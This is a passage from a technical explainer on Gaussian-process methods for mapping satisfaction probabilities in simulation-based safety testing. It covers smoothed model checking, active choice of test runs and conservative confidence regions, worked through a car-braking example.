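With only one condition, the exact answer is available, so the error can be measured. If the car passes all ten runs, the exact estimate of f under the probit with a prior variance of 1 is 11/12, or 0.917. Expectation propagation gives 0.915 and the Laplace approximation 0.901. The corresponding failure rates are 8.3%, 8.5% and 9.9%. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples from the posterior, avoids the bell-shaped approximation and is a useful check when the map is small enough to keep the extra computing time manageable.

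Once there is a normal approximation with mean μ and variance Σ for g at a new x, the probit gives a familiar result:

p = Φ(μ / √(Σ + 1)).

This is the margin formula with ε = 1, and g replaces the ratio of the mean margin to its spread. Pass/fail results give information only about that ratio, not about the margin in metres.

### Smoothed model checking

Bortolussi and colleagues introduced this pass/fail method to model checking in 2014 and named it smoothed model checking. They use a probit link, a squared exponential kernel and binomial counts, and approximate the posterior with expectation propagation.

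Their smoothness theorem covers continuous-time Markov chains, in which a system jumps between states at random moments and the next jump depends only on the present state. In an epidemic, for instance, the state is the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people, and each infection or recovery is a jump. The theorem requires the transition rates, which set how fast the jumps occur, to depend smoothly on the parameters and polynomially on the state. The epidemic model meets both conditions, since its infection rate is a constant times the number of susceptible people times the number of infected people. If the parameters also lie in a closed and bounded set, the probability of satisfying any contract in metric interval temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens within given times, is infinitely differentiable in the parameters.

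The proof starts from the fact that a complete history of jumps and times either meets the contract or does not, whatever the parameters were. The parameters affect only how probable each history is, and under the two conditions that probability varies smoothly. The proof then adds up infinitely many histories with ever more jumps. The derivatives grow no faster than a power of the number of jumps, while the probability of very many jumps shrinks much faster, so the sum stays finite. A second theorem shows that a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel can approximate any continuous function on such a set as closely as desired.

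The theorem doesn't apply to a driving simulator, which is not a Markov chain with polynomial rates. A slight change in light can also switch a neural network's output from "vehicle" to "no vehicle". The satisfaction function may still be smooth after averaging over obstacle colour, position and camera noise, because the switch happens at a different light level in each run. This is plausible, but testers have to check it against the runs.

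The 2014 experiment with 46 parameter values estimated the chance that fewer than four random events occur in a unit of time. That chance has an exact formula, so the authors could check their intervals as well as their estimates. They repeated each setting twenty times:

| Runs per parameter value | True values outside the 95% intervals | Separate runs per value for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
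| 1 | 11% | 11 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 20 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 34 |

With one run per value, the 95% intervals were too narrow, missing more than 5% of the time, but with ten runs they were about right. The advantage over separate tests fell from a factor of 11 to 3.4, because neighbouring results add less information when each value has many runs of its own.

The epidemic experiment mapped the probability that an infection dies out between times 100 and 120, as a function of the infection and recovery rates. With ten runs per parameter setting, the map differed by 3.7% on average from reference estimates that used 5,000 runs per setting. Of the reference values, 4.7% fell outside the map's 95% intervals. The map took 1.5 seconds on a laptop and the reference took about 13 minutes, roughly 500 times as long, but the reference was also much more accurate. About 100 separate runs per setting would have brought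 the average error down to four percentage points or less, so the saving at equal accuracy is nearer to tenfold.

The map also underestimated the satisfaction probability at high infection rates, where the probability changed very steeply with the recovery rate. Bortolussi and colleagues attribute this to the kernel, which assumes the same degree of variation everywhere. A braking map is likely to have a similar steep stretch at the speed where the car can no longer brake in time, close to the boundary the testers want to find.

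Simulation took most of the time in a third experiment, on protein production in bacteria. With 100 parameter settings and ten runs each, simulation took 160 seconds, choosing the kernel's parameters took 17 seconds, and predicting the satisfaction probability at 400 points took 0.3 seconds. With a driving simulator that needs a minute per run, the same 1,000 runs would take almost 17 hours, and fitting would add little to the total.

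### When there are too many runs to fit

Fitting gets slower as the data grow. Both routes invert a matrix with one row for each tested condition, and the work grows with the cube of that number, so ten times as many conditions take a thousand times as long. For pass/fail data, it therefore helps to repeat runs at the same condition and enter them as one binomial count. With 100 conditions and ten runs at each, the matrix then has 100 rows instead of the 1,000 it would have if every run were entered separately.

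Sparse methods shrink the matrix by choosing m inducing points, far fewer than the tested conditions, and using the values of g at those points to summarize the whole function. The computation needed to invert the matrix then scales with m cubed. *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (Piho and Hillston, 2021) applied this idea to smoothed model checking. Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) say that this method loses a good deal of accuracy, partly because it fixes the inducing points in advance, and that it enters each run as a separate observation.

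Their own version, stochastic variational smoothed model checking, moves the inducing points during the fit to where they help most. The first term of the evidence lower bound is a sum over tested conditions, which can be estimated from a small random batch of them. The computer can therefore improve q batch by batch without handling the full data set at once. They used up to 1,000 inducing points and batches of 100. They also applied the procedure to a Bayesian neural network, which puts a probability distribution over a network's weights and uses no kernel.

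They compared both with the original expectation propagation method on models of an epidemic, gene expression and a chain of protein reactions. The table gives the typical error and the average width of the 95% intervals, both in percentage points:

| Model and number of parameters | Error: original | Error: sparse process | Error: neural network | Width: original | Width: sparse process | Width: neural network |
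|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Gene expression, 2 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Protein chain, 3 | 7.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 34 | 3 | 12 |
| Protein chain, 4 | 10.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 68 | 3 | 15 |
| Protein chain, 6 | – | 1.9 | 1.6 | – | 3 | 9 |

The dashes mark the case where the original method ran out of memory. With four parameters it still ran, but it produced an interval 68 points wide, which is almost useless. The paper also reports an "accuracy", the share of test points at which the map's interval overlaps that of a reference estimate. The original method scored 99% on the same model, but an interval that covers two thirds of the scale will overlap nearly anything, so the score is meaningful only alongside the width.

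The sparse process has the opposite weakness, in that its intervals are too narrow. On randomly generated models with up to 20 parameters, they overlapped the reference only around 60% of the time, compared with about 95% for the neural network. Bortolussi and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the sparsification, which is known to cause it. In a safety test, intervals that are too narrow are more dangerous than ones that are too wide, because testers may stop when they should do more runs.

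In the paper's experiments, the variational methods were about as fast as expectation propagation on simple problems and faster on complex ones. Their training time on the random models grew in proportion to the number of parameters when the data set grew at the same rate, while the original method became infeasible beyond four parameters. The variational methods ran on a data-centre graphics processor, which helped their speed.

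These results concern large data sets, not the problem of having few runs. The two-parameter maps used 2,500 parameter settings with 50 runs each, or 125,000 runs. That is easy for a model of chemical reactions, but at one minute per run it would take a single driving simulator 87 days. A team with a few hundred or a few thousand tested conditions can usually compute with the full matrix, so it has no reason to accept the overconfidence of a sparse one.

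Other work replaces the Gaussian process. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) fits an approximating function to estimates from statistical model checking, with a guarantee that bounds the error and limits how often the error may exceed that bound. Like smoothed model checking, the method is for Markov models.

### Combining different kinds of results

A test programme rarely produces only one kind of data. The simulator may give margins, while a track test records only whether the car hit the target. Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025) fit such data together in *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*. They assume that all observations depend on the same latent function and are independent given that function. The evidence lower bound then sums one likelihood term for each kind of data, and the rest of the variational fit stays the same.

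Their experiments concern human perception and preference. In one, volunteers touched pairs of printed surfaces, said which felt rougher and rated their confidence from one to nine. Adding the ratings to the model improved its predictions for four of the five volunteers. The fifth gave the top rating almost half the time, so that volunteer's ratings carried little information.

They also use the method to include expert knowledge. In a study of how far a headset's cameras can sit from the wearer's eyes before the image looks distorted, they knew that with no displacement people can only guess, and are right half the time. They entered this as an artificial measurement of the latent function, with a chosen amount of noise. On three synthetic problems and one with real responses, this located the acceptable region better than adding made-up pass/fail results. But very strict constraints could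 make the results worse, because the model then adapted slowly to real observations.

The testers could use the same technique for the braking map, which gave an implausibly high satisfaction probability of 0.39 at 100 km/h. If they enter a mean margin of −4 m at that speed, with a standard deviation of 1 m, the estimate drops below 0.01. This constraint makes the map more conservative at 100 km/h. A constraint that treats the car as safe at some speed would raise the estimate without any run to support it, so the testers should leave it out of any map they use to justify operation.

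Wu and colleagues warn that the likelihoods must be compatible, meaning that the latent function must have the same meaning in each. Margins and passes meet this requirement if the noise is normal. A margin is then a noisy measurement of ȳ(x), and a pass has probability Φ(ȳ(x)/ε), with the same ȳ and ε. If the noise isn't normal, the two kinds of data imply different functions, and the fitted function is a compromise that may match neither. A single function also can't represent both simulated and real runs if the real car has a different mean margin at the same speed. *Deep Probabilistic Spatial Modeling for Multivariate Mixed-Type Responses* (2026) describes a model in which several kinds of response share the inner layers but each has its own output function. A simulator and a test track could be linked in a similar way if there are enough track runs to estimate how the two differ.

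## Choosing the next run

After two runs, the braking map has an estimate for every speed but little evidence behind most of those estimates. The testers could spread further runs evenly from 20 to 100 km/h, or they could use the map to find the speed at which one more run would be most informative, make that run, and update the map before choosing again. Machine-learning researchers call the second approach active learning.

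The testers begin with a few runs spread over all the conditions and fit a map to the results. An acquisition rule then scores every candidate condition, and the testers simulate the one with the highest score and refit the map with the new result. They repeat these steps until the budget runs out or a stopping rule applies. Most acquisition rules need only the map's current means and variances, so scoring a candidate takes far less computation than simulating it. In their first case study, Quindlen and colleagues scored a grid of 40,401 candidates to place 450 runs.

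The initial set can be small. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, fitted maps to pass/fail data and usually began with ten runs. They placed these with a quasi-random sequence, which fills the space evenly without lining points up in rows as a grid does. They also tried initial sets of up to 500 of the 750 runs. Their best rules for choosing later runs worked best with the smallest initial sets and only slightly worse with sets of up to 250. One weaker rule improved with more initial runs.

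### Scoring each condition separately

The simplest rule picks the condition with the largest variance. This fills gaps in the map but ignores the threshold. On the braking map it would pick 100 km/h, where the variance is 3.66 m², even though the car is not expected to stop in time there. Letham and colleagues tested two rules for pass/fail data that also reduce uncertainty everywhere. In problems with six or more parameters, both did worse than quasi-random runs. The opposite rule picks the condition whose mean is closest to the threshold. It can keep choosing runs along one stretch of the boundary and leave a wrong estimate elsewhere unchecked.

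The straddle rule, which Bryan et al. proposed in 2005, combines the two:

score(x) = 1.96 σ(x) − |μ(x) − t|.

Here μ(x) is the map's mean, σ(x) is its standard deviation (the square root of Σ), and t is the threshold on the same scale as the mean. The score is positive when t lies inside the 95% interval around the mean, where it isn't yet clear whether the value at x is above or below the threshold. A multiplier larger than 1.96 puts more runs at uncertain conditions. Letham and colleagues cite a comparison of several ways to set the multiplier, none of which worked consistently well.

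In the braking example, a satisfaction probability of 0.95 corresponds to a mean margin of 1.645 m, because the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m and Φ(1.645) = 0.95. The score at 40 km/h is therefore 1.96 × √1.34 − |1.69 − 1.645| = 2.22. The other speeds follow in the same way:

| Speed (km/h) | Mean μ (m) | Variance Σ (m²) | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.22 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| 30 | 2.35 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
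| 40 | 1.69 | 1.34 | 2.22 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 1.48 |
| 60 | −0.82 | 1.34 | −0.20 |
| 70 | −1.53 | 0.80 | −1.42 |
| 100 | −0.61 | 3.66 | 1.49 |

The rule picks 40 km/h because the map's mean there almost equals the threshold. The map's uncertainty is greater at 50 km/h, but its mean there is 1.2 m below the threshold.

If the run at 40 km/h leaves 1 metre to spare, the highest score after refitting is 1.82 at 20 km/h, followed by 1.55 at 100 km/h. The highest scores have therefore moved from the middle of the range to its two ends. Bryan et al. noticed that their rules sampled the edges too often. A condition at the edge has neighbours on one side only, which keeps its variance high. The prior mean of zero also inflates the score at 100 km/h, and a prior based on braking physics would remove most of that inflation.

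For pass/fail results, testers can apply the same formula to the latent function g, with t = 1.645 under the probit. Letham and colleagues instead applied it to the satisfaction probability f. The S-shaped curve that maps g to f is nearly flat where f is close to 0 or 1, so a large uncertainty in g may produce only a small uncertainty in f.

### Removing conditions that are already settled

In 2013, Gotovos and colleagues turned the straddle idea into a complete algorithm, called LSE for level-set estimation. At each step it computes an interval for every condition, μ(x) ± √β σ(x), where β sets the width. It then intersects this interval with all the earlier ones for the same condition, so that the interval can shrink but never widen. If the whole interval lies above t, give or take a small tolerance τ, the algorithm accepts the condition. If the whole interval lies below t, with the same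 tolerance, it rejects the condition. Either way, the condition is no longer a candidate. As Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor (2023), in *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation*, summarize the approach, it then samples the points of highest ambiguity. The ambiguity is

min(upper end − t, t − lower end).

At 40 km/h, with a multiplier of 1.96, the interval runs from −0.58 to 3.96 m. The threshold lies 2.22 m above the lower end and 2.31 m below the upper end, so the ambiguity is 2.22, the same as the straddle score. The two are always equal when they use the same multiplier and the intersection has not narrowed the interval.

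The classification step can save many runs. At 60 km/h the upper end of the interval is 1.45 m, below the threshold, so the algorithm would already reject that speed without a run there. This rejection depends on the kernel, and the algorithm would not test 60 km/h later to check it.

Gotovos and colleagues also proved a limit on the number of runs. The algorithm finishes after at most T runs, where T is the smallest number for which

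T / (β_T γ_T) ≥ C / τ².

In this formula, γ_T is the most information any T runs could provide about the function, and C depends on the noise. Halving the tolerance requires at least four times as many runs. The limit is also higher for functions that vary quickly and for maps with many axes, because γ_T grows faster for them. With the chosen confidence, every verdict is then correct to within τ if the function follows the assumed Gaussian process.

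The proof needs wider intervals than testers normally use. For 81 candidate speeds and 95% confidence, its formula gives a multiplier of about 4.5 at the third run. With that multiplier, the algorithm would not yet reject 60 km/h. Testers who use a multiplier of 1.96 to finish faster don't have the proof's guarantee.

### Improving the whole map

Quindlen and colleagues wanted accurate satisfaction probabilities everywhere, not only near one threshold. Their rule estimates how uncertain f is at a condition and how much a run there would reduce that uncertainty:

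score(x) = exp(−μ²/ε²) / (2πε²) × Σ² / (Σ + ε²).

The first factor is the squared slope of the curve that turns a mean margin into a probability, and the second is the fall in Σ after one run at x. The uncertainty in f is called the CDF variance, after the cumulative distribution function Φ.

The slope is steepest where the mean margin is zero and the car stops in half of its runs. On the braking map, the score is therefore 0.16 at 50 km/h but only 0.007 at 40 km/h, where the mean is close to the 0.95 threshold. The highest score, 0.32, is again at the poorly modelled 100 km/h. A rule that includes the threshold is a better choice for a map meant to show where f falls below 0.95.

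### Looking ahead to the whole region

All these scores measure only what a run would reveal about the condition being tested. But a run at 50 km/h is also evidence about 40 and 60 km/h. A look-ahead rule calculates how a run at each candidate condition would change the map elsewhere. If runs return margins and the noise level is known, the rule can calculate part of this change, the new variances, exactly in advance, because they do not depend on the margin's value.

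One such rule minimizes the expected number of wrong verdicts. Let q(x) again be the probability, given the runs so far, that f(x) ≥ p*. If the testers choose the more probable verdict at each condition, they are wrong there with probability min(q, 1 − q). Adding this up over the nine speeds from 20 to 100 km/h in steps of 10 gives 1.40 expected errors on the present braking map. A run at either 40 or 50 km/h would reduce the figure to about 1.10, while a run at 100 km/h would reduce it only to about 1.35, even though the straddle rule gave 50 and 100 km/h almost equal scores.

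Truncated variance reduction, which Bogunovic and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds up the variance over the conditions that are still unclassified. It picks the run that would reduce this total most for its cost:

score(x) = Σ [max(βσ²(x′), η²) − max(βσ₊²(x′), η²)] / cost(x),

where the sum covers every unclassified condition x′, and σ₊²(x′) is the variance after a run at x. The "truncation" is the floor η². Reducing the variance below this floor earns no credit, so the rule doesn't keep refining conditions that the map already knows well enough. Once all the unclassified conditions have reached the floor, the algorithm lowers it.

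Testers may also want a large permitted region quickly. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* proposes choosing the run expected to produce the largest accepted region. If testers accept a braking speed only when q is at least 0.975, none of the nine speeds qualifies yet. One run at 20 km/h would add 0.19 accepted speeds on average, compared with 0.16 at 30 km/h and 0.09 at 40 km/h. The rule therefore starts with speeds at which the car probably passes and tests those near the boundary later.

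Its inventors warn that the rule can return indefinitely to the conditions with the highest values if the prior already places every condition above the threshold, because no run could then enlarge the region. They prevent this by giving every candidate a minimum score proportional to its standard deviation.

### Looking ahead with passes and fails

With pass/fail data, the fitted map has no exact formula, so looking ahead seems to require two new fits for every candidate, one for a pass and one for a fail. Letham and colleagues found a way around this. Call the candidate x and any other condition x′, and write a = μ(x) / √(1 + σ²(x)). The run at x passes with probability Φ(a), which is the map's current estimate. Let Z be the probability that the run passes and that x′ lies below the threshold. Then

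P(x′ below threshold, after a pass) = Z / Φ(a)

P(x′ below threshold, after a fail) = (P(x′ below threshold) − Z) / (1 − Φ(a)).

These are ordinary conditional probabilities. The contribution of Letham and colleagues was to show that Z is a value of the two-variable normal distribution, which computers can evaluate quickly:

Z = BvN(a, b; ρ),

with b = (t − μ(x′)) / σ(x′) and ρ = −cov(x, x′) / (σ(x′) √(1 + σ²(x))), where cov is the current covariance between g(x) and g(x′). The result is exact if g has a normal distribution, which after pass/fail data is itself an approximation.

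Testers can compute several scores from these probabilities. One is the fall in expected wrong verdicts. Another is the fall in entropy. Entropy is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which is 1 bit when both verdicts are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. A third score, which Letham and colleagues introduced, is the expected absolute change in the volume of the region below the threshold.

An example with one condition shows how these scores differ. If all satisfaction probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally likely and the threshold is 0.95, then q is 0.05. A pass would raise q to 0.0975, and a fail would lower it to 0.0025. "Below the threshold" remains the more probable verdict either way, so the expected chance of a wrong verdict stays at 0.05 and the first score is zero. The expected entropy, however, falls from 0.286 to 0.243 bits, and the volume score is also positive.

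With a high threshold, one pass rarely changes a verdict, so a rule that counts wrong verdicts will often assign no value to runs that the testers need. This may help explain why that rule gave uneven results in the experiments of Letham and colleagues and seemed to explore too little in their eight-parameter problem. The entropy and volume rules worked well throughout.

### How much choosing well saves

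Quindlen and colleagues compared their CDF-variance rule with three alternatives on three simulated systems: choosing the run with the mean closest to zero, choosing the run with the largest variance, and choosing at random. All four methods started from the same random initial runs.

The first was an adaptive controller that had to keep a system within one unit of its planned path for 40 seconds, whatever the values of two unknown parameters. Each method began with 50 runs and added batches of ten until it reached 450. Over 100 repetitions, the average error in satisfaction probability was 29% lower with the CDF-variance rule than with the mean rule, 31% lower than with the variance rule and 35% lower than with random choice.

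In the second, four drones had to complete fire-surveillance tasks in winds of varying speed and direction. The rule's error was 10 to 20% lower than the alternatives' over 250 repetitions. In the third, an autopilot had to hold altitude to within 55 feet, and four parameters described the aircraft's initial orientation and inertia. The error was 27% lower than with the variance rule or random choice, but only slightly lower than with the mean rule. Quindlen and colleagues explain that there was little turbulence, so the satisfaction probability changed only in a narrow band around a mean margin of zero, which is where the runs chosen by the mean rule fall.

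These gains are averages over the whole map and do not show how accurately each rule located a boundary at 0.95.

For pass/fail data, *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* uses the epidemic model again. Its reference map took 2,000 runs at each of 400 parameter settings, or 800,000 in all. A smoothed map from 1,440 runs, ten at each of 144 settings, looked much the same. The 144 settings formed an ordinary grid, so the reduction came from pooling neighbouring results rather than from using earlier results to choose the next run.

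Piho and Hillston then tested whether choosing the settings helped a sparse model. They started with a 10 by 10 grid and added 300 points, using either the largest variance in f, the steepest slope of the fitted function, or random choice. For comparison, they also fitted an even 20 by 20 grid. The errors below cover the settings where the reference probability exceeded 0.02:

| Method, 400 training points | Mean error | Largest error |
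|---|---|---|
| Sparse, variance rule | 0.044 | 0.160 |
| Sparse, slope rule | 0.044 | 0.136 |
| Sparse, random choice | 0.049 | 0.210 |
| Sparse, even grid | 0.049 | 0.151 |
| Full model, even grid | 0.042 | 0.130 |

The active rules cut the mean error by about a tenth. The slope rule also reduced the largest error, but the variance rule's largest error was larger than the even grid's. Replacing the sparse model with a full one, without active choice, helped more than either rule. The paper gives no spread over repeated experiments, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

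### More parameters

Letham and colleagues ran a larger comparison, repeating every test 280 times. They study human perception, where a typical question is how faint an image can be before people stop seeing it, and each answer is right or wrong. They compared seven level-set rules with quasi-random choice on artificial problems with two, six and eight parameters. The threshold was 0.5 for the six-parameter problem and 0.75 for the others. They scored each map by how close q was to 1 for conditions on the correct side of the threshold and to 0 for the rest.

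With two parameters, every rule beat quasi-random choice, and the straddle was among the best. With eight parameters, the straddle and the rules that look ahead only at the tested condition did worse than quasi-random choice. The entropy and volume rules, which look ahead over the whole space, performed best on both larger problems.

Sampling near the edges explains much of this. Letham and colleagues counted a run as near an edge if any of its parameters was within 5% of either end of its range. In six dimensions, even a quasi-random set has 47% of its points near an edge, because only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the space is away from every edge. The volume rule placed 55% of its runs near an edge, and the whole-space entropy rule placed 80% there. An entropy rule computed only at the tested condition placed 99% there. A single pass or fail result barely reduces the high variance at an edge, so such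 a rule keeps choosing runs there.

They also tested the rules on a more realistic problem. One of the researchers judged 1,000 images that varied in size, contrast and other properties, and the team fitted a six-parameter model to the answers. They then treated that model as the truth and used it to simulate new answers for each rule to learn from. Again, only the whole-space rules clearly beat quasi-random choice.

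A driving map with two or three axes is closer to the two-parameter problem, so the straddle is a reasonable first choice. If the map has six axes, the testers should use a whole-space rule or no rule. They should also be careful about applying these results to a threshold of 0.99, where failures near the boundary are rare and each run gives less information about which side of the threshold a condition is on.

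### Choosing the averaged-out variation as well

So far, the simulator has drawn the averaged-out variation w at random. Testers who can set w may do better by choosing it along with the operating parameters. In *Adaptive Gaussian process surrogate models for efficient uncertainty quantification of flutter boundary*, Lu, Fereidooni and colleagues do this for flutter, a vibration that can destroy a wing. They map the probability of flutter over flight conditions such as speed, while properties such as the wing's stiffness vary from aircraft to aircraft. Their simulator's output is always the same for a given flight condition and wing, so they fit a Gaussian process to that output as a function of both, then average over wings.

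Several of their rules multiply the score by the probability density of w. For the straddle, this gives

score(x, w) = [1.96 σ(x, w) − |μ(x, w)|] p(w),

with the threshold at zero because flutter begins when the damping turns negative. A wing that hardly ever occurs gets a low score even if the map is very uncertain about it, since it contributes little to the average.

Lu and colleagues tested eight rules on an artificial function, a textbook wing model and a detailed airflow simulation, with 40 repetitions of each. On the first two problems, the weighted rules did much better than the plain straddle, and rules based on the entropy at or near the tested point were the most accurate by the end. After 250 runs on the airflow problem, every look-ahead rule had a median error below 0.01, and the whole-space look-ahead rules had the lowest errors, at a little over 0.001. A widely used polynomial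 method had an error of nearly 0.1 after 3,027 runs.

The comparison favors the Gaussian process in two ways. The airflow simulation was too slow for so many repetitions, so Lu and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian process fitted to 2,161 simulations, which meant the rules were tested on the kind of function they assume. They also didn't include a Gaussian process with evenly spread runs, so the results don't separate the benefit of the rule from that of the model.

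The time spent choosing the next run hardly matters when simulation is slow. The slowest rule took under three minutes to make 100 choices, while one airflow simulation takes nearly three hours. But in Piho and Hillston's epidemic model, simulation was so fast that the variance rule made the whole job take about 40% longer than fitting an even grid.

### Repeating a condition or trying a new one

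If a simulator always returns the same result for the same inputs, repeating a run is pointless. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017) study such systems in *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*. Their rule picks the condition whose verdict has the highest entropy, because one run there settles it.

On a smooth map, running a nearby condition is usually better than repeating the same one, although repeating has some value when results vary between runs. After one run at 40 km/h, the braking map has a variance of 0.57 m² at that speed and 1.02 m² at 50 km/h. A second run at 40 km/h would reduce these to 0.36 and 0.78 m². A run at 50 km/h instead would reduce them to 0.39 and 0.50 m², which is almost as good at 40 km/h and much better at 50 km/h.

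The same reasoning applies to pass/fail results. Every condition needs several runs only if each must be estimated from its own runs alone. Letham and colleagues built their maps by adding one response at a time at the condition that scored highest, with no fixed number of repeats.

Repeated runs at the same condition are still useful for checking the noise and keeping the fitting matrix small. They also matter near an abrupt change, such as the light level at which street lamps switch on, because a condition there may need enough runs of its own to support a verdict.

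### Running simulations in parallel

A team with ten computers will want to run ten conditions at a time. Taking the ten with the highest scores doesn't work well, because they tend to be close together. If the testers score the braking map at every whole km/h, the straddle scores at 40, 41 and 42 km/h are within 0.05 of each other, and runs at those three speeds would largely duplicate one another.

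To choose a batch of runs, Lu and colleagues pick the best condition, add the map's prediction there as if it were a measured result, and refit before picking the next. The variance around the chosen condition falls, so the next choice usually lies elsewhere. In the braking example, adding the predicted 1.69 m at 40 km/h lowers that speed's score from 2.22 to 1.44, and 20 km/h becomes the second choice with a score of 1.83. Once the batch is full, they run all its simulations at once and replace the predictions with the real results. In their tests, batches of five were about as accurate as choosing one condition at a time, for the same total number of runs.

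Piho and Hillston group a random pool of candidates into clusters and consider only the cluster centres, which are some distance apart. Quindlen and colleagues draw the batch at random, using a method that favours high scores but is unlikely to pick two similar conditions together.

On a test track, the time needed to change conditions also matters. The track team can change the car's speed in seconds but may have to wait hours for dusk. Kearns and colleagues study a similar problem, in which a drone maps the edge of a cloud of wildfire smoke and has to limit how far it flies. If distance didn't matter, the best plan along a line would be to halve the interval containing the edge with every measurement. When distance matters a lot, the drone should take smaller steps while the interval is long and move closer to halving as it shrinks. For a braking test, this suggests finishing the speeds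 needed at one light level before waiting for the next, even if choosing runs by score would mean switching back and forth between light levels.

### When an even spread is good enough

Letham and colleagues found quasi-random runs surprisingly hard to beat in high dimensions, and they point out that many studies of level-set estimation never compare their rules with quasi-random runs. They give two reasons. First, the boundary is a surface that may cross the whole space, so finding it takes runs nearly everywhere, whereas most of the space soon becomes irrelevant when the goal is to find a single best point. Second, pass/fail results are noisy. At a satisfaction probability of 0.75, one result has a standard deviation of 0.43, almost as large as the entire range of probabilities in their perception tasks (0.5 to 1). Early maps are therefore poor, which leads to poor choices of the next run.

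An even spread also makes sense when simulation takes little compute or the threshold isn't settled. Runs concentrated around 0.95 may be badly placed if a regulator later asks for 0.99. If testers know the possible thresholds in advance, they can add up the scores for all of them, as *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation* proposes for its own rule.

Active choice helps most when each run takes a lot of time or money, the map has few axes, and the boundary covers a small part of it. The braking car meets all three conditions. Even then, it is sensible to spread some of the runs, perhaps a fifth, evenly across the map. Those runs can reveal a failure in a region wrongly marked as safe, which a rule aimed at the known boundary would be unlikely to test.

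## Deciding when to stop and how far to trust the map

An acquisition rule always produces another run, so the testers need a separate rule for stopping. When to stop depends on what they want to claim about the component, and they can easily mistake a weak claim for a strong one.

### Four claims about the same map

| Claim | What it says |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | The map's estimate at x is at least p* |
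| Pointwise | Given the runs, f(x) is at least p* with 95% probability at one stated x |
| Simultaneous | With 95% probability, f(x) is at least p* at every accepted x at once |
| Average | The mean of f over the accepted region is at least p* |

The braking map built from two runs shows how much a pointwise claim can differ from the best estimate. At 30 km/h, the estimated satisfaction probability is 0.96, just above the threshold of 0.95. But the estimated mean margin is 2.35 m with a standard deviation of 0.89 m, so its one-sided 95% lower bound is 2.35 − 1.645 × 0.89 = 0.88 m, which corresponds to a satisfaction probability of Φ(0.88) = 0.81. The two runs therefore support a claim of only "at least 0.81", which is below the threshold, so the testers can't accept that speed yet.

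Two more runs at 30 km/h, each with 3 metres to spare, would raise the lower bound to 0.97. A separate test needs 59 straight passes, and the difference comes entirely from assuming that the noise is normally distributed with a known spread.

An average can hide weak conditions, as the 99% pass rate did. *Quantifying Local Model Validity using Active Learning* (Lämmle, Bogoclu et al., 2024) maps where a trained model's error stays within a tolerance. In its opening example, the error is within tolerance with 80% probability over all inputs, but the model is valid only in some parts of the input range.

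### Accepting a whole region

Small risks of error add up over a region, as they did in the separate tests of 100 cells. *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons* (2025) explains the same problem for confidence intervals. If ten independent verdicts each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

The errors on a Gaussian process map are not independent, so the joint probability must be computed from the process itself. Suppose the testers have made ten runs at 30 km/h, with an average margin of +3 m, and none at any other speed. The prior, length scale and noise are as before. If they check each whole speed separately, they can accept everything from 24 to 36 km/h, because the probability that f reaches 0.95 is 0.96 at both ends. But the probability that all thirteen speeds are acceptable is only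 about 0.92. The runs fix the margin at 30 km/h, so a function that drops on one side tends to rise on the other. The two ends therefore rarely fail together, and their 4% risks add up to nearly 8%. Shrinking the region to 25–35 km/h raises the joint probability to about 0.96.

Statisticians call the smaller region a conservative estimate, or an inner confidence region. It lies entirely inside the truly acceptable set with a stated probability. An outer confidence region contains the whole acceptable set with a stated probability, so the testers can reject everything outside it. The conditions between the two are undecided.

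To find a conservative estimate, the testers compute q(x), the probability that f(x) is at least p*, for every condition and draw several thousand functions from the fitted process. They add conditions to the region one at a time, from highest q to lowest. After each addition, they compute the share of drawn functions that are at least p* at every condition included so far, and they stop before that share falls below 95%. *Estimating orthant probabilities of high dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2016) presents a faster way to compute this joint probability, which is hard to compute accurately when the region contains thousands of conditions.

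Testers can also use the inner region to choose their runs. *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets* (2016) points out that earlier adaptive methods concentrated on recovering the boundary and did not control false acceptances. Its method instead chooses runs to reduce the uncertainty of the conservative estimate.

Another method starts from a simultaneous confidence band, a pair of curves that enclose f at every condition at once with 95% probability. *SCoRES* (2025), a software package, defines the inner region as the conditions where the lower curve is above the threshold, and the outer region as those where the upper curve is above it. The band doesn't depend on the threshold, so the same 95% covers every threshold at once. That helps if a regulator may change p* later, but the inner region is usually somewhat smaller than one built for a single threshold.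 *Mixed-Precision GPU Acceleration for Confidence Regions of Spatial Excursion Sets* (2026) describes a similar calculation that sets the cutoff from the extreme values of many functions drawn from the process.

If the inner and outer regions nearly coincide, the testers have located the boundary well. A wide gap usually means they need more runs. *Spatial Confidence Regions for Piecewise Continuous Processes* (2025) gives another possible cause, a plateau where the function equals the threshold over a whole area. In that case, more runs may not close the gap. The coverage of the paper's regions is asymptotic, so it approaches the stated level only as the data grow.

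Brunel, Balesdent and colleagues (2026), in *Active learning strategy for excursion-set confidence regions of functional simulator outputs*, tested how well outer regions work with few runs. An outer region around the unacceptable conditions does the same job as an inner region for the acceptable ones. Their simulators have random inputs, and each run returns a whole surface, such as the pressure over a vehicle. On an artificial problem, they started with 20 runs and added 60 more, and repeated this 20 times. They compared the probability that the region contained the random set with the value it should have had. The median relative error fell from about 5% to 0.05%, compared with 0.5% for evenly spread runs.

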